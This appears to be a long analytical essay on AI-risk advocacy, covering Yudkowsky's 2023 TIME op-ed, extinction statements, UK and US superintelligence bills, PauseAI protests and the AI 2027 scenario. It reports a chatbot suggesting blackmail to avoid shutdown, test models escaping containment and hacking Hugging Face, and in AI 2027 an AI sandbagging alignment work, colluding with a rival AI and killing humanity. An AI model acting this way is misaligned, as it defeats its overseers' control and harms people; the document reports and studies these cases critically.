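None of these interviews came with a measurement of listeners' beliefs before and after, so the case for or against the format depends on transcripts and the reactions of people who chose to write about the interviews. The closest thing to a comparison is a title change that Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described to the Berkeley video makers. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. Spartz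 then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is a single example without a control, and it shows only what made people click.

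## The March 2023 op-ed calling for a worldwide shutdown

TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on 29 March 2023. He had about 2,000 words to explain himself, compared with hours on podcasts. An open letter released the same day asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the article so that it would still be topical.

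### How much of the argument fitted

Yudkowsky wrote early in the op-ed that if anybody builds a superhumanly smart AI in conditions "remotely like the current circumstances", everyone on Earth will most likely die. He stated the condition clearly but was less careful about the probability. By the end he had dropped "most likely" and wrote "everyone will die", and he gave no number anywhere. One LessWrong reader objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support such a claim without stated uncertainty.

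Yudkowsky argued at some length for only one of the five premises, that there may be no second try. He wrote that researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In his view, people who get it wrong the first time can't learn from the mistake, because they are dead. He added that a company might cross a critical threshold without noticing, since nobody can calculate the thresholds in advance. His figure of thirty years is a guess, because the time one problem took is weak evidence of how long another will take. He left out Christiano's reply that people can learn a lot from weaker systems first.

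Yudkowsky supported the premise that a much more capable system would win by comparing humanity to a 10-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus fighting Homo sapiens. These comparisons show how lopsided such a contest would be, but they assume the gap in capability. They give no reason to think that AI will get so far ahead, or that it will do so before anyone can react. The 11th century is also an odd choice because people then were about as clever as people now but lacked a thousand years of accumulated tools and industry. The comparison illustrates well how one side could have weapons the other can't foresee, but it doesn't show how quickly a clever newcomer could build them.

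Specialists argue most about whether training instils the intended goals, and Yudkowsky only asserted his view on this. He wrote that it is possible in principle to make an AI care about people but that nobody currently knows how, and he described today's systems as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". He didn't use the comparison with evolution that Pope had just attacked, but he offered no other argument.

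The remaining premises hardly appear. To explain why an AI would harm people it doesn't hate, he repeated the line about atoms that he had used on Bankless. He mentioned systems that "optimize hard" only in an aside, and said nothing about why a system would resist being switched off. He spent three paragraphs on whether AI might be conscious, though he had said the danger didn't depend on it. A LessWrong commenter found it hard to blame people for being unconvinced, since the article says AI will kill everyone and sketches how, but barely explains why.

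Yudkowsky did mention one rival approach, OpenAI's hope of having a future AI do the work of alignment. He wrote that hearing this "ought to be enough to get any sensible person to panic". He did not tell TIME's readers that a version of the idea had a serious defender in Christiano. He also wrote that DeepMind had "no plan at all", without mentioning that it had an alignment team or that eight of the team's members had rated his list of lethalities the year before.

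The most personal passage quotes an email from Yudkowsky's partner, whose daughter Nina had lost a tooth as GPT-4 was doing well on standardized tests. Yudkowsky described grief over a child who might not grow up as "the insider conversation". A LessWrong reader called this misleading because the email came from the partner of one insider with unusually extreme views. Another reader replied that they had felt the same grief about their own daughter for about two years. TIME's readers had no way to tell how common it was among researchers.

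### The policy he asked for

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train the strongest models, and would track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years. The cap would have to fall because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly strong models.

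Lowering the cap on training compute over time also addresses Yudkowsky's objection in *AGI Ruin* that restraint only buys time while software keeps improving. This works at least until training methods become so efficient that ordinary, untracked machines are enough to train a dangerous system.

He would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology, provided it was not trained on internet text and could not talk or plan, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all. He wrote that if the United States acted first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

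In the article, he said that he and his partner would regard such a policy as a miracle. In a note two days later, he wrote more bluntly that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. "I expect that we all die," he wrote.

### The airstrike and nuclear sentences

Much of the argument over the op-ed was about two sentences on enforcement. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be less afraid of a shooting war than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the other, he wanted diplomats to state openly that stopping AI from causing extinction was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also said nuclear-armed allies should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

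On a careful reading, Yudkowsky was describing what governments should be prepared to do to protect a ban that did not yet exist. Some critics took him to be calling for violence, for the immediate bombing of data centres, or for the use of nuclear weapons. He accepted a risk of nuclear exchange, without saying who would start it, but he did not propose launching one.

He responded with two notes on Twitter. In the 30 March note, he argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that honest writers admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, he wrote, and an effective treaty may mean war or sanctions that starve families. He wanted to state these harms so that opponents could argue the treaty was not worth them. He denied that this made him an advocate of "violence", a word he said people ordinarily use for unlawful force.

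A LessWrong commenter rejected the distinction, writing that a person shot by the police is no less dead. The same commenter opposed bombing data centres but sympathised with Yudkowsky's bluntness, arguing that anyone who wants such a treaty to work has to support enforcing it. In much of the quarrel over "violence", both sides knew what Yudkowsky was proposing and disagreed about what to call it.

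In the note of 31 March he explained that the nuclear sentence meant the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that striking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary. He mentioned Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

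The note clarifies who would use nuclear weapons, but when Yudkowsky quoted his own sentence in it, he replaced the words about "a full nuclear exchange" with an ellipsis and explained only the part about running some risk. Countries run some risk of nuclear war whenever they confront a nuclear power. Ranking the prevention of nuclear war below another goal is a much bigger commitment, though it makes sense for someone who thinks that people would survive a nuclear war but not a superintelligence. The Latin Times did report the part he left out, that he considered a shutdown more important than "preventing a full nuclear exchange".

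Most of the magazine's readers probably never saw the notes. Yudkowsky wanted a copy of the article on MIRI's blog because TIME's page was full of advertisements and had a paywall in some countries. The person who reposted it on LessWrong wrote that this version "adds some clarifying notes" from Twitter, which implies that TIME's page did not include them. Someone also posted the full TIME text on the Effective Altruism Forum, with two notes at the end. The clarification therefore reached people who followed Yudkowsky on Twitter or read the forums, many of whom already knew his views.

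Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he was still accusing some opponents of inventing quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. He is right that he used neither phrase, and the claim about nuking is false. "Bombing" is closer, since an airstrike on a building is a bombing, but it leaves out that a government would be enforcing a treaty against a "rogue" data centre. Without that context, a reader could think he wanted individuals to carry out attacks. He argued that such an attack would be wrong, and also useless because the other data centres would keep running and a ban has to work everywhere.

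### Whether the threat would make war more likely

A forum member, jacquesthibs (2023), posted extracts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters argued more carefully about enforcement. David Mathers pointed out that attacking countries that had never signed a treaty is not a way of enforcing it. Daniel_Eth replied that a country openly building biological weapons could expect retaliation whether or not it had signed the convention against them. He thought a smaller country would probably give way to diplomacy or sanctions before anyone used force. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, and thought Yudkowsky was unusual only in his frankness.

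Another commenter found two precedents, Israel's strikes on the Osirak reactor and, in 2007, on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither led to war. But someone else noted that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. The precedents suggest that a strike on a weak holdout need not lead to war, but they offer little evidence about the holdouts Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about nuclear exchange.

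One forum critic made the fullest case against the threat by imagining it reversed. In this scenario, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI is about to kill everyone and threatens to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1 percent. Giving in would invite further ultimatums, so the United States would more likely speed up its research and hide its data centres. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war. A large coalition would face the same problem if one nuclear power refused to join. The critic added that countries frightened enough to make such threats would have other options, such as cutting off a holdout's chip supply or spending enormous sums on alignment research.

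In his note of 31 March, Yudkowsky responded to the fear of an accidental war with an example in which Britain, the United States and China agree that a large Russian GPU cluster could kill everyone, and tell Russia in advance that they will destroy it. He argued that wars start when one country misjudges what others will fight over, so being explicit makes war less likely. This is a good answer to that fear, but it doesn't help with a government that understands the threat of attack, doesn't believe the cluster is dangerous and refuses anyway.

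In 2026 he gave an easier case, imagining that North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, was building a secret data centre from stolen chips. The United States and China would threaten to destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubted that North Korea would retaliate, since it would know the consequences. Russia has thousands of warheads and could decide to retaliate.

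Whether the threats are justified depends on how much an enforced ban would lower the risk of extinction, compared with how much the threats would raise the risk of nuclear war. Forum members often argued as if it depended only on the chance of doom. One commenter who put that chance below 20 percent called the plan "absolutely insane", while others thought 10 or 15 percent was enough to justify it. But a person could support the threats at a 10 percent chance of doom if they would work, and should oppose them even at 99 percent if they would fail.

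### Whether the article would put people off

The day after publication, jacquesthibs wrote that the proposal wouldn't work and would make the field lose credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world: "I expect this will just alienate people." A day later jacquesthibs was less sure. Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter, and jacquesthibs now thought rich and powerful people might put much more money into alignment.

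A commenter called lilly doubted that the article would alienate people and tested it on four friends. None of them worked on AI, belonged to the effective altruism movement or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and lilly had discussed AI risk with only one before. All four favoured slowing down or adding safeguards. Two thought the tone was overdone, given what they called missing links in the argument. One of the two couldn't see why an AI would want our atoms, and compared the argument to Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence from the idea of God.

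This is a tiny sample of one person's clever friends, but nobody did even this much for the podcasts. Three of the four said that the experts, or Yudkowsky himself, knew much more about the subject than they did. One said that disagreeing with him would be like an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist. They were relying partly on his authority, and they could not have learned from the article how many other experts disagreed with him. In lilly's summary, none of them mentioned airstrikes or endorsed an indefinite ban. They took the article as a reason for caution and drew from it a much milder policy than the one Yudkowsky had proposed.

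One forum member still had the old fear of publicity and objected to the test itself, worrying that the article could drastically change a newcomer's opinion of effective altruism. In response, lilly pointed out that TIME had 1.6 million print readers and that the article never mentioned effective altruism.

Other commenters considered longer-term effects. NickLaing argued that extreme positions can increase support for moderate groups working on the same cause. Brian Tomasik thought alarming the public was the most plausible way to slow AI down, though it would anger developers. He also worried that if a few years passed without disaster, people would decide the warnings had been exaggerated and be harder to alarm next time.

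A reader on LessWrong criticised the op-ed's tone with a story from a novel by Sten Nadolny. A passenger realises that the pilot is about to make a fatal mistake and wants to convince the stewardess as fast as possible. He works out that to do this he must speak slowly enough not to be dismissed as a hysteric. The reader thought that anyone who considers an issue worth risking nuclear war over should take more care with how talk of nuclear war sounds to people.

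### What the frankness gained and cost

Yudkowsky said in 2026 that he spelled out the airstrike partly because critics would otherwise say he had not realised that somebody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty". This seems right, since a worldwide ban that any country could ignore would achieve very little, and readers deserve to know what they would be supporting. The article also got attention, and within two days a reporter had raised it at a White House press briefing.

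Only some of the press coverage focused on the airstrikes. Futurism built its story around bombing data centres and began by reporting a call "to militantly put an end to" AI. Business Insider opened with the demand to "shut it all down", and the Latin Times concentrated on Yudkowsky's warning that everyone would die. Three stories can't show what most readers took away, but they show that an editor could summarise the article without leading on the bombing.

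The downside is clearer in how Yudkowsky spent his own time. He wrote two notes, totalling well over a thousand words, on Orwell, lawful force, the world wars and nuclear deterrence. They give no further reasons for thinking that AI is dangerous, though that was the part of the article that most needed support.

A sympathetic writer would have kept the demand for a ban and dropped both disputed sentences. Yudkowsky could also have kept and expanded them. In his 2026 essay, he says that the weapons would be conventional, that diplomacy comes first, and that the remaining chips would run in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He is just as open about force there, but much harder to misread. A good deal of the confusion in 2023 therefore probably came from the word limit and the one-day deadline. Better wording still would not have won over everyone, because he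 was proposing that a coalition be ready to attack countries that had never agreed to the ban.

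## One-sentence statements and campaigns for a ban

Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown ran to about 2,000 words. Between 2023 and 2025, two American nonprofits published three much shorter statements, two of them only a sentence long, and collected signatures from people who agreed on little else. Campaigners have since taken a similar demand to legislators in London and Washington.

### Three statements and their signatories

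The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Yudkowsky thought too weak to sign, called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to impose one if the labs would not agree. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules to ensure that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

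The letter was vaguer about the danger. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilization, so anyone worried about one of the four could sign. Its main text did not use the word "extinction". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, and the total later reached 31,810. The institute soon published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), with a disclaimer that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. No leading company paused in the six months after the letter.

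At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it named extinction explicitly, and it included none of the letter's demands. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

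In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Extinction appears only in a paragraph of context, at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence.

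Hinton and Bengio signed again, and the Future of Life Institute newsletter also listed Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck, Kate Bush and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Researchers from the leading AI companies signed, but the newsletter highlighted the executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang rather than the three chief executives from 2023. The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, but the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015.

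### What one sentence leaves out

The 2023 sentence contains none of the five premises of the forum argument. It gives no probability. Even a small chance of extinction might deserve as much attention as nuclear war, so someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can sign alongside someone who puts it at 95. It gives no mechanism either, so one signatory may fear an AI that takes over and another a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Signatories can also disagree about whether the catastrophe would come in five years or eighty, and whether the remedy is a shutdown, a licensing system, more money for alignment research, or making sure that their own company develops the technology first.

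There is a good case that this was honest. The center explained in the preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that worried people would learn how many others were worried too. More detail would have defeated that purpose, because each added clause would have put off some signers who were just as worried.

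The list of signatories also gave the public good evidence that Yudkowsky was not alone in taking the danger seriously, which his interviews and op-ed had not done. Pope and Christiano both took it seriously while disputing much of his argument, but a TIME reader who found him too extreme could have concluded that the danger was one man's obsession.

Readers fill in what a one-sentence statement leaves out, and the center encouraged them to. It headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk, but the signatories had agreed only on how much priority it should get. The release also described the coalition as "establishing" that extinction from AI is one of the world's most important problems, but signatures can establish only that many experts believe this.

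Leaving out the remedy also meant that people could sign the sentence without changing what they did. An AI company's chief executive could endorse it and then train a larger model. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who followed public reactions found that the most common complaint was that the labs wanted regulations to suit themselves. The same person pointed out that most signatories were academics, who had nothing to gain from such regulations, but thought another criticism did apply to professors, which was that they could sign and change nothing about their own work.

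The 2023 statement is good evidence that worry was widespread among experts, but it hardly shows that they supported any particular policy. Sam Altman's signature, for example, should not be counted as support for a ban.

The 2025 statement called for a prohibition, so signing it would conflict with the plans of any company trying to build superintelligence. But it doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, which countries the prohibition would cover or who would enforce it. In the forum post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, one supporter took the statement to mean waiting until the risk of everyone dying was very low, though not zero. Another signatory might expect the conditions never to be met and regard the ban as permanent.

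The statement also calls for banning a result, superintelligence, without saying which training runs to stop. Yudkowsky had warned in TIME that a company might cross a critical threshold without noticing. If he is right, a law against superintelligence would have to set its limit somewhere below superintelligence, and people who signed the same sentence may want very different limits. The pause letter was less ambitious, but it specified which training to pause, that of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

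### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, the British group that pays YouTube creators to cover AI risk, has had to turn this kind of agreement into legislation. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined its campaign, and named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its backers. The campaign's text, as quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, said that specialised AI helps science and medicine but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the governing Labour Party had promised in its manifesto, but not yet for a ban. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, was already saying that countries should prohibit superintelligence.

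The group then worked with individual legislators. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate by asking what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). The group also promoted an amendment, backed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, to create an "AI kill switch". ControlAI noted in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could give superintelligence its first legal definition.

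ControlAI wrote the next proposal itself, with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system in the United Kingdom and commit the country to seeking an international agreement. It would also require the precursors of such systems to be monitored and restricted, which partly addresses the problem of where to draw the line.

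Sobel made the public case in PoliticsHome before he introduced the bill. He wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything resembling today's technical methods", nobody will control it and it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He kept the forum argument's condition about today's methods, in nearly the words Yudkowsky had used in TIME. But he wrote "will" for every prediction and gave readers no sign that alignment researchers disagree about them.

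UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) confirms that Sobel, the MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, brought a motion on artificial superintelligence to the Commons on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law. The government had already rejected the proposed ban and was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

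Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, ControlAI published a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counted more than 70 MPs and peers among the signatories, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The list is impressive for such a drastic proposal, though shorter than the earlier one calling for regulation, as one would expect once the remedy became more specific.

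### Checking Miotti's op-ed

That same month, the website of LBC, a British radio station, published Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The article, about 700 words long, opens with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer. Most of its facts are correct, but it is misleading about how governments were responding.

Miotti wrote that a swarm of "rogue OpenAI agents" had broken out of containment and into another multibillion-dollar company over the summer. This is broadly right. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other services. The episode is evidence that a leading company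 can fail to contain its systems, but it is much weaker evidence about systems able to overpower governments, which Miotti wants to ban.

He also wrote that leading researchers, Nobel laureates and the companies' chief executives had repeatedly warned that superintelligence would pose an extinction risk. The 2023 statement supports this claim, although it refers to AI in general and gives no probability. He fairly described the executives as calling only for "pacing" development. He was also right that Bannon, Rice and the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs had signed the 2025 statement, but he left out its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

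The claim about political momentum is the weakest. Miotti wrote that things can move very quickly once governments understand the risk, and his example was the letter to Burnham, which came "just three days after Coxon's warning". But Sobel had already announced that he would introduce a bill in September, and ControlAI had been recruiting parliamentarians since the year before. The letter looks more like the product of a long, well-organised campaign than of politicians suddenly understanding the risk. It also didn't come from the government, and Miotti didn't mention that the government had rejected the bill the day Sobel introduced it.

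Miotti described superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "powerful enough to outcompete humanity" that "no human can control". Christiano, Pope and Yudkowsky had been arguing about whether a system much cleverer than people would be uncontrollable, and this definition assumes that it would. If a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, Miotti does not need to argue that training would fail to give it the intended goals, and hardly anyone could want to build one. The Future of Life Institute's context paragraph describes superintelligence only as outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a person could sign the institute's statement without accepting Miotti's description.

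Miotti was also vaguer than Yudkowsky about force. He wanted a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and make "sure no one else builds it", using "credible deterrence" and the West's hold over the chip supply. He did not say whether the coalition would respond with sanctions, sabotage or war if a country went ahead anyway. His wording is unlikely to cause the kind of trouble that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes did, which Yudkowsky spent the next two days explaining.

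### The Sanders and Casar bill

Miotti counted an American proposal as part of the momentum. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a "forthcoming" bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it on 23 September, according to their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and a company could be forced to dissolve.

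It would also pause all advanced AI development until the new department had written safety rules. Miotti had said that ControlAI's draft for Congress would not restrict other AI development, so the two bills have the same main provision but differ on most of what AI companies do.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. The early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. The later version covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A prosecutor would need to know which definition applied, although people can sign a one-sentence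 statement without choosing between them.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted an OpenAI safety researcher who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. They disagree about how likely catastrophe is but support the same law, which is the kind of agreement defenders of short statements hope for. The newspaper thought the bill was unlikely to pass, since Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump was resisting broader federal oversight.

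### PauseAI and street protest

PauseAI campaigns in public for a halt. An organiser of its American branch told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the group welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. It forbids members to do anything illegal. Its protests have been small, and one organiser put attendance in San Francisco at a steady 25 to 40. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi found a brief PauseAI protest so ineffective that he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week.

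In March 2026 Trazzi organised a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Soares spoke. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One demand was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does too, which is reasonable but hard to turn into a slogan. The following month someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, and PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

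One critic on LessWrong feared that small protests would mean most people first heard about the subject from "those crazy fringe protestors". Elmore's side answered that large protests grow out of small ones. Neither side had good data. A PauseAI volunteer suggested that the critic put on a T-shirt, hand out flyers on a busy street and write down what people said. The volunteer expected a quarter to a half of passers-by to be open to talking about extinction, and the rest to be much more interested in unemployment, military uses or deepfakes.

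### The dispute over precision

That expectation has divided advocates. John Sherman, a former television producer who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's TIME article, thinks campaigners should take "side roads" through people's worries about their children, their jobs and the data centre behind the school. The writer Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement because he expects it to adopt bad policies and abandon extinction, the concern it was meant to address. He also thinks it would waste the field's best asset, the credibility of its experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that those who take part will shape the result.

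Leicht's fear has some basis. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. The forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* reports that this law would have to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity", so the bill did cover extinction, but alongside very different concerns.

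Others disagree about how carefully to speak. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum, who had received nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words, thought that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have changed the public debate, but that the field had "killed all the momentum" by insisting that matters were not so simple. The member proposed frightening people first and hedging once they are paying attention, and cited a Donald Trump slogan about Canada as a model of technique, while calling Trump a liar.

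The example counts against the proposal. If a technique works just as well for a false claim, being persuaded by it is no evidence that the claim is true. The second stage also works only if the same audience comes back for the qualifications, and most of TIME's readers probably never saw Yudkowsky's qualifications.

A commenter on LessWrong disagreed, writing that advocacy is "very frequently tied to bad epistemics", meaning bad habits of reasoning. The commenter argued that the people who mattered already knew about the problem, and that a popular movement might do what environmentalism had done to nuclear power. The worry about reasoning is fair, but later events have weakened the case for relying on insiders. Transformer lists President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act among the insiders' successes, then notes that Trump rescinded the order and that the EU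 was preparing to dilute and delay the act.

Both commenters assumed that precision takes more words. Yet the 22-word statement of 2023 is more careful than most of the longer texts, because "the risk of extinction" is a much weaker claim than "everyone will die". Sobel's condition about today's methods added only a few words to his article, and replacing "will" with "could" would have added none. A short message can be accurate if its author is willing to claim less, but advocates who want to frighten people into acting may not be. The Center for AI Safety reached the limit of what it would accept with Sherman, its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that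 the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

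## AI 2027: a dated forecast written for the public

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, an online story that follows AI development month by month until a superintelligence takes over or people manage to stay in control. They released it with technical supplements supporting its dates and other details. The story was much more specific than the one-sentence statements, which gave no dates, or Yudkowsky's remark to Bankless that the world might have three years left or fifteen.

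Daniel Kokotajlo, who later appeared in the Sanders video, led the project. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher. Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story and introduced it to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing AI 2027*. In a similar scenario from 2021, Kokotajlo got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

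The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not urging anyone to do anything. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. A forum critic had faulted MIRI for making no new predictions about the years before doom, and *AI 2027* made dozens of such predictions.

### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American developer is ahead. In 2025 AI agents can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 has sped up OpenBrain's algorithm research by 50 percent. By the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

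In the scenario, events speed up in 2027. China steals Agent-2 in February. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any person. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and the company makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

Agent-4 also has the wrong goals, and *AI 2027* explains how that might happen. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check the answers. Agent-4 therefore comes to value success, and treats the company's rules the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Suspicion grows when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment work, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives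 then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

Readers then choose an ending. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor wins the government's trust by giving excellent advice. By 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems have secretly agreed to merge into a joint replacement. In mid-2030 the replacement kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control. The authors wrote this ending second, asking what would most likely lead to that outcome from the same point. They warned that they did not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

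All five premises of the forum argument appear in the story, including those that Yudkowsky barely touched in TIME. The story also includes several developments his critics expected. OpenBrain studies a series of weaker systems, uses AI to help with alignment research, and gets a warning before it is too late. Things still go wrong, because the evidence is ambiguous and nobody wants to lose the race. A story can show how the critics' hopes might fail but not how likely that is, and AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending.

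### How the model arrived at a date

The story's dates started out close to Kokotajlo's estimate, and the team published a supplement to justify them. For *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but thirty times faster and cheaply enough to run thirty copies for every human engineer.

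The simpler of AI 2027's two forecasting models starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, so its "time horizon" at that reliability was 15 minutes.

The forecasters next had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose about six weeks of work. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the ways METR's tests are easier than real jobs. They estimated that AI systems' horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run rate of about seven months and faster recent ones. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. Both gave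 most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time.

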